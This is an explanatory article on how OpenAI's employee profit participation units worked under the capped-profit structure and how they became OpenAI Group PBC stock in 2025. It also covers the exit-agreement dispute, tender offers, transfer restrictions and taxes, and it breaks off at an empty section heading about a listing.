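# How OpenAI employees' profit participation units became OpenAI Group PBC stock in 2025

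## What employees held before: profit participation units

Until 28 October 2025, OpenAI employees held profit participation units, which were rights to a limited share of OpenAI's future profits. That day, board chair Bret Taylor announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that OpenAI had completed a recapitalization, which turned its for-profit business into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a company with stockholders that must also advance a stated mission). According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all holders now own the same type of ordinary stock.

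### A nonprofit competing for researchers

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit has no owners, so it has no shares to give its staff, and the founders were looking for a substitute before they had hired anyone. In June 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator and later OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to Elon Musk, who became OpenAI's biggest early backer, that researchers receive a competitive salary and Y Combinator stock. Altman wrote that their upside would then be "uncorrelated to what they build", which should remove some of the conflict. In November, Musk replied to a later version of the plan that Y Combinator stock on top of a nonprofit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives". The online post *OpenAI email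 archives* collects both messages, which were released in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

The plan went ahead anyway, and by February 2016 Greg Brockman, a co-founder, was paying the founding team $275,000 a year plus 0.25% of Y Combinator stock. New recruits got $175,000 and a $125,000 bonus, which they could take in Y Combinator or SpaceX stock. Rivals paid far more. Brockman listed one candidate who earned $800,000 a year at Facebook and another who earned $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock at Google. Altman testified in May 2026 that he had also given early employees equity interests from his own holdings, worth a multiple of the $3.75 million he donated to the nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

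Computing power was a much larger expense. In a timeline of its quarrel with Musk, OpenAI (2024) says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars' worth. Donors were unlikely to give that much, so in March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a nonprofit-controlled partnership that it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, the profit cap, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI wanted to raise capital and "attract employees with startup-like equity". The partnership employed about 100 people at the time.

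Staff got units because of the company's legal form. A partnership or a limited liability company has members rather than stockholders, and a contract can define each member's claim on profits as narrowly as its drafters wish. Ordinary stock has no upper limit on returns, so if OpenAI had issued it in 2019, the nonprofit would have kept only its own percentage of any enormous success. In Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023), Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, compared OpenAI equity to a bond that is gone once the company has paid it out. After the last payment, he said, OpenAI would be a nonprofit again. On the nonprofit's board, only directors without a financial stake could vote on payouts to investors and employees.

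### What a unit was

A profit participation unit (PPU) was a unit in an OpenAI limited liability company that gave an employee a capped right to share in future profits. It differed from the instruments technology companies usually give employees.

A share is a piece of a company, and its holder can sell it to anyone who believes in the company's prospects, even if the company has never made a profit. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed now, so the employee has to pay that price and gains only if the share is worth more. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to deliver a share, or its value, once the employee has met stated conditions, usually a period of service. PPUs resembled RSUs in that staff did not have to buy them, but an employee who had completed the service period held a claim on distributions of profit rather than a share.

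When OpenAI offered a recruit "$2 million in PPUs", it valued the units at the price investors had most recently paid to buy them from employees, according to Levels.fyi, a website that collects pay data, quoted by Raines in *OpenAI isn't selling equity*. The Information reported one such price in 2023, when investors bought what it called employee profit units at a valuation of about $27 billion. The dollar figure in an offer was therefore an outside buyer's estimate of future profits. Raines, writing in 2024, when OpenAI was on course to lose as much as $5 billion in a year, concluded that a holder's units are worthless if OpenAI never turns a profit and the holder never sells.

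That contrast with shares is slightly overstated, because stock in a failed start-up is also worthless. Raines's point applies to a company that is sold or, like Uber, goes public while losing money, because its stockholders still collect. It is less clear whether PPU holders would have collected. The staff agreement gave them distributions under a section on dissolution and liquidation as well as the section on ordinary distributions, so they had some claim if OpenAI was wound up. The terms of that claim are not public.

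### How high the cap was

The limits on investors' profits are fairly well documented. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion, and it expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. The post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* adds that Altman described the cap in 2021 as "single digits now", apparently for new investments. It also cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, the cap would double in about four years.

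Payouts to employees were reportedly capped at ten times a grant's original value. Under that cap, an employee whose grant OpenAI valued at $2 million when it made the offer could receive at most $20 million from it, however profitable OpenAI became. If the units' share of profits would otherwise have come to $50 million, the employee would have kept $20 million and the nonprofit would have taken the other $30 million.

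Both the multiple and the $2 million example appear to come from Levels.fyi rather than from an OpenAI document, and no public contract confirms them. The 2019 announcement gives a number only for first-round investors, and the published pages of the staff agreement contain no cap clause. The same multiple may not have applied to everyone. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that it negotiated the cap in advance with each limited partner, and its paperwork used "limited partner" for employees as well as investors. Sutskever told the Stanford audience that the earlier a person joined, the higher the cap, but he explained this by the need to attract the first investors, so it is unclear which group he meant. Ten times may well have been the standard cap for staff at some point, but it is unknown whether it applied to every grant.

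Levels.fyi also said, according to Raines, that all PPUs had the same value, which doesn't fit easily with a cap of this kind. If each unit's ceiling was a multiple of its price at grant, an early, cheap unit would reach its ceiling long before a recent, expensive one, so a careful buyer should have paid less for it. A single price for both suggests that buyers thought the ceilings were too distant to matter, or that the units they bought came with different terms.

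### The Aestas agreement

By 2023, staff held their units through two companies, Aestas, LLC and Aestas Management Company, LLC. Vox published part of the first company's agreement in May 2024, Business Insider reported. The agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), dated 10 April 2023, is the closest thing to a staff contract that outsiders can read. Altman signed it for the manager, an OpenAI entity named OpenAI GP, LLC, and again for the members, for whom OpenAI GP acted as attorney-in-fact.

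The cover carries a warning that the duty to OpenAI's mission comes before any obligation to make a profit, that "The Company may never make a profit", and that the company may put any or all of its cash flow back into research without owing the members anything. Holders therefore could not force a payout, even if OpenAI was profitable.

Vesting, the process by which an employee earns a grant over time, followed the industry's usual pattern. Nothing vested until the first anniversary of the grant, when a quarter did. The rest vested in equal monthly instalments over the next three years, about 2.1% of the grant a month. Someone who left 18 months after receiving a $2 million grant would have earned 37.5% of it, or $750,000 at the original valuation, and lost the rest. OpenAI could agree different terms with any individual. It halved the one-year wait, known as a cliff, in April 2025 and has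 since ended it, according to Fortune's *Amid talent war OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025).

Even vested units were hard to transfer. Section 7.2 barred members from transferring any part of their interest, directly or indirectly, without the company's consent. A transfer was void from the start if it would have pushed the company above 2,000 holders of record or brought it under various securities and tax rules. The way to sell was through a tender offer, a sale organised by the company, in which the manager decided who could take part, how many units they could sell, and at what price.

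Section 7.3 let the company require a member to withdraw, completely or in part, if neither the member nor the member's family affiliates still worked for OpenAI. The company could also require withdrawal if it had "Cause", if the member had misused confidential information, or if it decided in good faith that the person's continued membership would be materially adverse to its interests. A withdrawn member received no payment for leaving, lost all unvested units, and became an "assignee", who kept the economic rights of the vested units but could not vote or inspect the books.

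Employees could still lose those vested units. Under section 7.5, anyone who left had 60 days to sign a general release of claims against the company and the other members, in a form acceptable to the company. If they didn't sign, all their units, including vested ones, were reduced to zero as of the day they withdrew. If the company had removed someone for Cause or for being materially adverse to its interests, it could at its sole discretion cancel their units and demand back distributions already paid. Under section 7.8, it could also buy out any assignee at any time for cash equal to "Fair Market Value". Ordinary stock plans also contain buyback rights, but here the company held nearly all the discretion, and employees could not sell elsewhere without its consent.

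The public copy contains only the cover, pages 45 to 53 and the signature page, so it is difficult to judge how harsh the agreement was overall. Sections 1 to 5, 9 and 10 are missing, along with most of section 6, nearly all of section 8, and the schedule of members. Sections 4 and 5 covered the allocation and distribution of profits, so a cap clause, if the agreement had one, was probably there. The definition of Fair Market Value, which determined whether a forced buyout paid a fair price or imposed a penalty, is also missing.

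### The dispute over leavers' units

These powers became a public issue in May 2024, when Kelsey Piper of Vox reported, in a passage that Willison reproduced, that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise OpenAI and could lose all their vested equity if they refused or later broke it. An exit letter and general release from that year support her report. OpenAI (2024) gave departing employees 60 days to sign the release in order to keep their vested units. The release contained a promise not to disparage the company and let OpenAI recover the equity of anyone who broke that promise. Section 7.5 of the Aestas agreement, in the published pages, refers only to releasing claims; OpenAI added the non-disparagement promise through the release form.

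Altman wrote on X that "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop" and that he had not known of the practice. Vox then published the Aestas agreement with his signature on it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reported that he called the episode one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running OpenAI. On 23 May the company wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) also reported that OpenAI would remove the non-disparagement clauses from its exit papers and release most former staff from them, except where the clauses bound both sides. Quartz published the company's statement that it had never taken vested equity away, even from people who did not sign.

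No reported case contradicts that last statement, and the retreat removed the threat that had alarmed people. But it was narrower than it may have looked. OpenAI promised not to use its power to cancel vested units, but the promise did not remove that power from the agreement or limit OpenAI's right to buy out former employees or to decide who could sell in a tender offer.

### Units or restricted stock units

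One report suggests that OpenAI employees' equity was not all in PPUs, but included restricted stock units (RSUs). *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees* (Goldman, 2024), published in Fortune, described a sale of staff equity to the Japanese investor SoftBank at $210 a share. According to an unnamed source, sellers "must have been issued restricted stock units more than two years ago" to take part. Read literally, this means OpenAI first granted RSUs no later than December 2022.

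The other evidence does not fit this date well. The Aestas agreement, signed four months later, provides for tender offers of vested units and describes no RSUs in its published pages. The 2024 exit letter also mentions only units. In May 2025, Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati, in *What OpenAI's Governance Reversal Means*, still described the company as preparing to switch "profit-sharing units" to more traditional stock. A limited liability company also does not ordinarily have stock to deliver. Most likely, Goldman's source, or the company when talking to its staff, used the familiar term "RSUs" for the profit participation units. It is also possible that OpenAI had begun promising some recruits future stock. No public document shows when it made its first true RSU grant.

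Most staff can safely be described as holding PPUs from the capped-profit years until October 2025. Grants came from either Aestas, LLC (formerly OpenAI Holdings, LP and Aestas LP) or Aestas Management Company; the exit letter allows for either. Sutskever said in 2023 that the founders other than Altman also held capped equity, while Altman had none. OpenAI has not disclosed how many people had units from each company, or on what multiples.

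## What employees received in October 2025, and what removing the cap was worth

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it wanted to replace its capped equity with a more conventional kind. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) traces the plan partly to SoftBank, which had made new funding conditional on OpenAI becoming a corporation without a profit cap. The first version of the plan would also have ended the nonprofit's control. OpenAI dropped that part after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, but it kept the change in equity.

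### The exchange

On 5 May 2025, Altman gave employees the clearest early description of the change in a letter published in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (OpenAI, 2025). He promised "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". He wrote that the cap had made sense when it looked as if one company might dominate the development of artificial general intelligence, but no longer made sense now that there were many such companies. He added that the change was "not a sale". Employees would exchange one claim on the company for another rather than being bought out.

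OpenAI gave California formal notice of the transaction on 10 and 13 October. On 27 October the state agreed not to object, on terms set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware's attorney general issued a similar statement on 28 October. At 8:07 that morning, Delaware's corporations office approved the new company's certificate of incorporation, according to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. OpenAI announced the closing that day. Employees who had held capped claims on future profits now held shares with no upper limit on their value.

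OpenAI has not published the exchange ratio for the swap, meaning the number of shares that each unit became, or explained whether units with different caps converted at different rates. It probably turned unvested units into unvested stock on the same vesting schedule, as companies converting from a limited liability company usually do, but no public document confirms this. The Aestas agreement allowed the company to demand a release of claims from departing employees and to buy out former employees. It is unclear whether the terms of the new stock keep, soften or drop those powers.

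A stock market listing should eventually settle some of this, because a company going public has to describe its share classes and staff equity plans in a registration statement, called an S-1. OpenAI filed one confidentially in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, but no public version had appeared by early December.

### Share classes and votes

OpenAI's statement that all holders own "the same type of traditional stock" is true only in a loose sense. The certificate authorizes 17,870,000,001 common shares and about 5.5 billion preferred shares in several series. If the company is wound up or sold for a low price, preferred holders usually get their money back before common holders do. OpenAI probably meant that every share gains in proportion as the company grows, which is how the new stock differs from the old units. The share totals in the certificate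 are maximums, so they don't help in working out how many shares a unit became.

The one extra share in the common total is probably the OpenAI Foundation's Class N common stock. Fried and Reiter, citing the certificate, write that the Foundation has a majority of the votes in any election of directors as long as it owns one Class N share. The California memorandum describes this as the "sole power" to appoint the board of OpenAI Group PBC.

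It is unclear which class of stock employees received. The memorandum requires the Foundation's written approval before the company creates any new stock that votes on directors, except for Class B common stock, such as shares issued to pay for an acquisition. That exception would be unnecessary if Class B had no such vote, so employees can probably vote for directors if they hold Class B, though the Class N vote will always outweigh theirs. If they hold another class, they may have no vote on directors.

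Stockholders other than the Foundation can remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months, but only with two-thirds of the voting power outside the Foundation. At closing, Microsoft held 27% of the company, which was more than a third of the 74% held outside the Foundation. If those shares all carry equal votes, employees and the other investors cannot remove a director without Microsoft's support. The Foundation can also fill any vacancy immediately with a person of its choice. Fried and Reiter conclude that the removal power has "little bite".

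Some of the board's decisions may cost employees money. A Delaware public benefit corporation must ordinarily balance its stockholders' financial interests against its mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. But on safety and security, OpenAI's certificate requires directors to consider only the mission and protects them from liability for doing so. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and advocates who monitor the restructuring. Stockholders could not have objected that the delays hurt the share price. The Foundation must also approve any sale of the company, however attractive the offer is to staff.

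Employees have had a good deal of influence without votes. When the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. The board gave way two days later. The force of that threat depended on how hard the staff would have been to replace, which the recapitalization did not change. The Foundation still held its Class N stock in September 2026, and Not For Private Gain found no amendments to the certificate since the closing. The group asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers would survive a listing.

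### How much of the company employees own

OpenAI says that on the day of the closing, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and investors together held the remaining 47%. The Information put the employees' share at 26%, coincidentally the same as the Foundation's. That would leave about 21% for investors other than Microsoft, so the two sources' figures are compatible.

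Employees did not yet own all of the 26%. In January 2026 The Information reported that they had about $80 billion in vested equity, which is 16% of a company valued at $500 billion. The other 10%, worth $50 billion at the same valuation, was a pool of stock that OpenAI had reserved for staff. It is unclear whether the pool was entirely for future grants or also covered stock that OpenAI had already promised but staff had not yet earned. It is also unclear whether the 26% included former employees, as OpenAI's 47% did.

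Dilution is the fall in each holder's percentage when a company issues more shares. If the ownership figures already count the pool reserved in advance, grants from it do not reduce anyone's stated percentage, but shares sold to new investors do. By mid-2026 OpenAI's valuation was $852 billion, and in September Not For Private Gain put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion. Those figures imply that the Foundation's share had fallen from 26% to about 23.5%. If the employees' vested 16% shrank at the same rate, it became about 14.4%, worth about $123 billion before adjusting for stock that vested or that staff sold in the meantime.

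OpenAI's proposal that several AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake could also dilute employees. OpenAI has not clarified whether it would issue new shares, which would cause that dilution, or contribute shares that existing holders gave up.

Altman took no stock in the recapitalization, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. He had held no equity under the capped structure either, so removing the cap brought him no direct gain.

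### What removing the cap was worth

The effect on an employee depended mainly on when OpenAI made the grant. Suppose it made two grants, each worth $1 million at the time and subject to the reported staff cap of ten times the original value. It made the first at a valuation of $27 billion, the valuation at which investors bought employees' units in 2023. It made the second at $157 billion, the October 2024 valuation cited in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

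A grant grows less in value than the company does, because some of the increase in the company's valuation belongs to new shares. The Foundation's stake was one source of dilution. According to a press report from November 2023, the nonprofit had held about 2% of the for-profit business, along with its right to profits above the caps. If that is correct, everyone else's combined share fell from 98% to 74%, a cut of about a quarter.

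| | Grant at $27 billion | Grant at $157 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in valuation to $500 billion | 18.5 times | 3.2 times |
| Value of the grant without dilution | $18.5 million | $3.2 million |
| Value after the Foundation's larger stake | $14.0 million | $2.4 million |
| Most the old cap allowed | $10 million | $10 million |
| Value above the cap | $4.0 million | None |

The older grant had passed its cap, and removing the cap was worth at least $4 million to its holder on these assumptions. The gain was probably larger. The capped units could never have paid out more than $10 million in total, perhaps over many years, so a buyer would have offered less than that for them. Sales of new shares to investors between 2023 and 2025 would have reduced the gain, but they would have had to dilute the grant by about a further 28% to bring its value down to the cap.

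The newer grant was far below its cap. With the same dilution, the cap would have cost the holder nothing until OpenAI's valuation reached about $2.1 trillion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of only $1.25 trillion in December 2026. But removing a distant cap still has some value. Suppose the grant had a 90% chance of ending up worth $2 million and a 10% chance of ending up worth $20 million. Its average outcome would be $3.8 million without a cap and $2.8 million with a $10 million cap. The cap would take about a quarter of the grant's expected value, even though the holder would most likely never reach it.

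Both examples assume that OpenAI converted units according to their share of the company, regardless of how close each unit was to its cap. OpenAI could instead have given fewer shares for units near their cap, in which case early employees gained less than the table suggests and other holders received the difference. The missing exchange ratio would show which method it used.

Employees had probably received some of the gain before October 2025, through the prices at which they sold their units. By October 2024, OpenAI's valuation was already 5.8 times its 2023 valuation of $27 billion. Ignoring dilution, someone who bought a 2023 unit at the October 2024 price could have received at most 1.7 times that price before the unit reached a tenfold cap, while a newly issued unit could still have paid ten times its price. Yet old and new units reportedly had the same value.

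The simplest explanation is that buyers expected the cap to be removed, although they may also have received units on new terms. SoftBank, which bought staff equity, had particular reason to expect the change because it also demanded an uncapped corporation as a condition of its funding. The plan for conventional equity was public from December 2024, and OpenAI confirmed the end of the cap in May 2025. The $500 billion valuation was therefore almost certainly based on uncapped stock. No buyer has published how it calculated its price, so it is impossible to separate the value of removing the cap from the rest of OpenAI's growth.

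### The dispute over the nonprofit's share

The recapitalization transferred the nonprofit's claim on profits above the caps to stockholders, including employees. Critics argued that the nonprofit received too little in return. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, argued for giving it more than 50% of the company, Transformer reported. Not For Private Gain was more cautious, noting that 26% was a clear improvement on the stake reportedly under discussion in January 2025, which was worth about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company. It wrote that it would welcome the outcome if the 26% stake and the warrant together roughly matched the expected value of what the nonprofit had given up, but it considered this unlikely and called anything less a loss for the public.

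OpenAI had rejected similar criticism before the deal closed. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California to protect the charity's assets, and the following month OpenAI accused them of "serious misconceptions" in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). OpenAI's main argument for the final terms is that the nonprofit now owns a valuable stake that it can use soon. The stake was worth about $130 billion at closing, and Taylor wrote that it gave the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the old structure, the nonprofit would have received most of its money only after OpenAI had paid investors and employees up to their caps, which might never have happened.

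A simplified calculation makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose the nonprofit had held 2% and all the other holders would have reached their caps once OpenAI had generated $5 trillion for its owners, with everything above that going to the nonprofit. (The $5 trillion is invented, because OpenAI has not disclosed the caps in full.) At a total of $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $100 billion under the old structure, compared with $1.3 trillion from a 26% stake. The two amounts would be equal at a total of about $6.6 trillion. At $20 trillion, the old structure would have paid the nonprofit $15.1 trillion, compared with $5.2 trillion from the new stake.

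So the exchange leaves the nonprofit better off unless OpenAI succeeds well beyond the point at which the caps would have applied, in which case the nonprofit is far worse off. Raising or lowering the $5 trillion figure does not change this pattern. The argument for a stake above 50% depends on success on that scale being reasonably likely, and OpenAI took that possibility seriously enough in 2019 to create the cap.

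The Foundation's warrant, a right to receive more shares later, covers part of this gap. The Foundation receives shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires average growth of about 16.6% a year, and it receives more the higher the price is above that level. Employees' stock has no cap, but the extra shares would dilute it, so part of any gain beyond tenfold would go to the Foundation. The size of that part is unknown because OpenAI has described it only as "significant additional equity". Not For Private Gain also objected to the 15-year deadline because it gives the nonprofit a financial reason to favour speed when caution might serve the public better.

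OpenAI also says that independent financial advisers counselled the nonprofit's board, which approved the terms unanimously. Delaware's attorney general listed fair financial treatment of the nonprofit among her aims, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. California's attorney general agreed not to object to the deal, on the basis that it was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit.

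That condition is limited evidence of fairness. The California Attorney General stated in the same memorandum that he was "expressly and solely relying" on information and representations from OpenAI, and the document contains no valuation of the profits the nonprofit gave up. The advisers presumably produced one, but OpenAI has not published it.

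## Turning the stock into cash: tender offers, transfer limits and a possible listing

OpenAI Group PBC's stock does not trade on an exchange, so employees cannot simply sell it whenever they want. As of December 2026, they still got cash for their stock mainly through tender offers, which OpenAI had run for years before the recapitalization, when staff were selling PPUs.

### How a tender offer works

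OpenAI and the buyers agree on a price before employees decide whether to sell. In 2023 they negotiated for months, while OpenAI was also seeking billions of dollars from Microsoft, according to Victor and Woo's *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*. Some later sales used the price of the latest funding round. The October 2025 sale set a new price that valued OpenAI at $500 billion, up from $300 billion earlier that year, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale*.

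Holders then have a few weeks to choose how much to sell. US securities rules require a tender offer to stay open for at least 20 business days. In 2025 staff had until the end of September to opt in (Particle.news, *OpenAI Upsizes Employee Share Sale to $10.3 Billion at $500 Billion Valuation*), and OpenAI had completed the sale by 2 October.

Only people who have held their equity for two years can take part. According to Goldman's account of the SoftBank sale in Fortune (2024), the two years run from the date OpenAI issued the equity. On that basis, someone with a standard four-year grant has earned half of it by the time they can first sell. If the two years ran from vesting instead, the wait would be at least three years. Sales are also infrequent. An employee who received a grant in November 2023 would have missed the October 2025 sale by a month, and the next large one came in August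 2026.

Former employees can sell too. OpenAI told staff in June 2024 that current and former employees would take part equally in annual tender offers. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, three founders of its rival Anthropic, could therefore apparently sell if they still held OpenAI equity. But in the SoftBank sale that December, OpenAI guaranteed former employees only $2 million in sales, although each person could sell up to $10 million.

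The difference would have mattered if people had offered more equity than SoftBank would buy. About $2 billion was eligible, and SoftBank would buy at most $1.6 billion. Companies often handle an excess by cutting every seller's amount by the same percentage, which would have been 20% if all the eligible equity had been offered. The lower assurance for former employees suggests that OpenAI would have cut their sales first.

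OpenAI's October 2025 stock sale had too few sellers. OpenAI had authorised sales of up to $10.3 billion, but holders sold only about two-thirds of that, Newsio (2025) reported. OpenAI had also raised the limit per person from $10 million to $30 million because outside investors wanted more stock, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Employees Reaped $6.6 Billion in Pre-IPO Stock Sale*.

More than 600 people sold, and about 75 of them reached the new limit. Those 75 would have received about $2.25 billion, a third of the total, and the rest about $8 million each on average. The limit stopped some people from selling more even though OpenAI had authorised another $3.7 billion in sales. The buyers may not have committed the full amount. OpenAI may also have wanted its longest-serving staff to keep a large stake so that they had a reason to stay.

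### The main sales

| Date | Buyer | Price | Amount sold | Limit per seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Outside investors | About $27 billion valuation | Not reported | Not reported |
| February 2024 | Investors led by Thrive Capital | $86 billion valuation | Not reported | Not reported |
| Late 2024 | SoftBank | $210 a share | Up to $1.6 billion | $10 million |
| October 2025 | Thrive, SoftBank, Dragoneer, MGX and T. Rowe Price | $500 billion valuation | $6.6 billion | $30 million |
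| August 2026 | OpenAI | $852 billion valuation | About $7 billion | Not reported |

OpenAI had planned the February 2024 sale for 2023 but delayed it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024). Particle.news' summary, *OpenAI Employees Sell $6.6 Billion in Shares in Pre-IPO Tender*, gives a valuation of about $400 billion for October 2025. The $500 billion in the table is more reliable because Reuters and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valuation Reaches $500 Billion, Topping Musk’s SpaceX* (2025) each attribute it to a person familiar with the deal.

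The published totals differ mostly because they cover different sales. By June 2026 The Information had counted at least eight sales worth more than $9 billion in total. SoftBank's purchase and the October 2025 sale account for about $8 billion of that, which leaves roughly $1 billion for six or more smaller sales. The August 2026 buyback brings the total to about $16 billion. 李's *IPO前再套现*, relaying a CNBC report, gives a total of more than $15 billion, but for only three sales.

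The same article dates the $6.6 billion sale to October 2024, a year too early. The error probably arose because OpenAI raised the same amount from investors that month. That money went to the company, whereas the proceeds of the 2025 sale went to staff.

### Whether the conversion made the equity easier to sell

Staff were able to sell their units before the recapitalization turned them into stock. The $6.6 billion sale closed 26 days before the conversion, so the sellers were selling units, although press reports called them shares.

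The prospect of conversion probably raised the price. Particle.news reported that early grants had risen more than 100-fold by the time of the sale. This is further evidence that buyers expected OpenAI to remove the cap, unless the earliest grants had caps much higher than the reported tenfold limit.

The conversion created stock that OpenAI can list on an exchange, and it made buybacks simpler. When a corporation buys and cancels its own shares, each remaining share represents a slightly larger part of the company. OpenAI could have bought back capped units, but it would have had to work out how much each unit could still earn before reaching its cap, and how retiring the unit would affect the nonprofit's claim on profits above the caps.

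In August 2026, OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of stock from current and former employees instead of bringing in outside investors, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Planning had begun around the time of the $122 billion funding round in March, and the buyback used that round's $852 billion valuation.

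The arrangement put OpenAI on the opposite side of the trade from its staff. Outside buyers such as SoftBank or Thrive would also want a low price, but OpenAI had little reason to help them get one. As the buyer, OpenAI saved money if the price was low, and it knew more about its prospects than most sellers did. In September, it proposed raising money at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, according to EconoTimes. Investor interest fell short of that, but on 6 November investors wired $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*.

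An employee who sold $1 million of stock in August could therefore have had about $1.45 million by November if they had kept it, allowing for a little dilution. This somewhat overstates the gain from waiting, because new investors usually buy preferred shares, which are worth more than common stock if the company does badly. Those who sold in August also had cash, and nobody forced them to sell. Still, a five-month-old price was a poor guide to what the stock was worth, and those who kept their shares gained from the low-priced buyback.

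Even the two largest sales converted only a small part of what staff owned. Employees had about $80 billion in vested equity in January 2026, so the October sale had turned roughly 8% of their vested holdings into cash. The August sale was about 6% of the roughly $123 billion their stake was worth by mid-2026. Both sales were still very large by the standards of other private companies. Current and former employees of private companies sold about $1.7 billion of shares in 2025, according to figures from the equity-management company Carta cited in 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). Carta's figure evidently leaves out OpenAI, whose October sale alone was almost four times as large.

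### OpenAI's control over private sales

Between tender offers, an employee needs OpenAI's written consent to sell. *Unauthorized OpenAI Equity Transactions* (OpenAI, 2025) prohibits any direct or indirect transfer of the company's equity without that consent and states that such a transfer is void. The notice is dated 16 July 2025, before the conversion, but it refers to "all OpenAI equity" and was still on the company's website in June 2026. The earlier Aestas agreement also left the decision to the company.

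The ban also covers pledges, so an employee can't offer the stock as security for a loan without permission. OpenAI also warns against forward contracts, in which a holder typically takes cash now and promises to deliver shares after a listing. It gives similar warnings about special purpose vehicles, which are companies set up to hold a stake on behalf of several investors, and digital tokens that track the stock.

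A buyer in an unauthorised deal may end up with something that has "no economic value", and OpenAI says such a deal may invalidate the underlying equity, so the employee could lose the shares as well as the sale. Whether a court would let OpenAI cancel an employee's stock outright is untested. But Delaware law generally allows a corporation to enforce a transfer restriction against buyers who knew about it, and the public notice makes it harder for buyers to claim they didn't know.

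OpenAI still has ordinary reasons to want this control. For example, a private company with 2,000 holders of record may have to start publishing financial reports. The count excludes most employees who received their shares as pay, but includes outsiders who buy from them. 金融界 reports that some employees sell through separate private transactions, but that company-led sales remain the main channel.

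### Tax on a sale

Advisers to OpenAI staff commonly say that the US government taxed profits on PPUs as capital gains but taxes RSUs as ordinary income. The top federal rate is 20% on long-term capital gains and 37% on ordinary income. At those rates, the tax on $1 million is $200,000 or $370,000, before state taxes and some smaller federal ones.

The advisers are right about RSUs. The value of the shares counts as wages when the company delivers them, and only growth after that date is a capital gain.

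The tax treatment of PPUs depends on whether they qualified as a "profits interest", a share of a partnership's future profits that would pay nothing if the partnership sold everything and closed on the day of the grant. Under the Internal Revenue Service's Revenue Procedure 93-27, a worker who receives such an interest for services to the partnership generally owes no tax at that point. Most of the profit on a later sale is then a capital gain. One exception is for a holder who disposes of the interest within two years of receiving it. OpenAI's two-year holding rule probably came from this exception, since the periods match.

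It is unclear whether PPUs qualified as profits interests. OpenAI quoted them to recruits at the full price investors had paid, whereas a true profits interest has no claim on value that already exists when the company grants it. The published pages of the Aestas agreement don't include the terms that would settle this.

Exchanging partnership interests for a corporation's stock is often tax-free in the United States, and Altman's description of the conversion as "not a sale" is consistent with that. If the exchange was tax-free, staff who received stock for vested units will owe tax on the earlier growth only when they sell, mostly at the lower rate. New recruits paid in RSUs would be taxed less favourably. The two-year exception does not apply to ordinary stock, so if OpenAI has kept its holding rule since the conversion, the reason is more likely to be retaining staff than tax.

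### Donating equity to charity

OpenAI's transfer ban applies to gifts as well as sales, so staff could donate equity only with the company's agreement, which it gave in late 2025. Many then moved unsold equity into donor-advised funds, according to Particle.news. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor gets a tax deduction immediately and later recommends which causes should receive the money.

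The timing suited people who had just sold, because donating equity could reduce the tax on their gains. Suppose an employee made a $30 million capital gain in the October sale, had no other income, and gave a fund another $9 million of equity that had cost almost nothing. A donor can usually deduct the full market value of stock held for more than a year, up to 30% of that year's income. The $9 million deduction would save $1.8 million in federal tax at the 20% rate. The employee would also avoid the $1.8 million in tax due on selling the donated equity.

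Conversion probably made these gifts easier to accept. A charity that owns part of an operating partnership can owe tax on its share of the business's profits, but it largely avoids that tax if it holds ordinary stock. The fund still has to sell the stock before it can make grants, which requires OpenAI's consent or a listing.

### Where the listing stands

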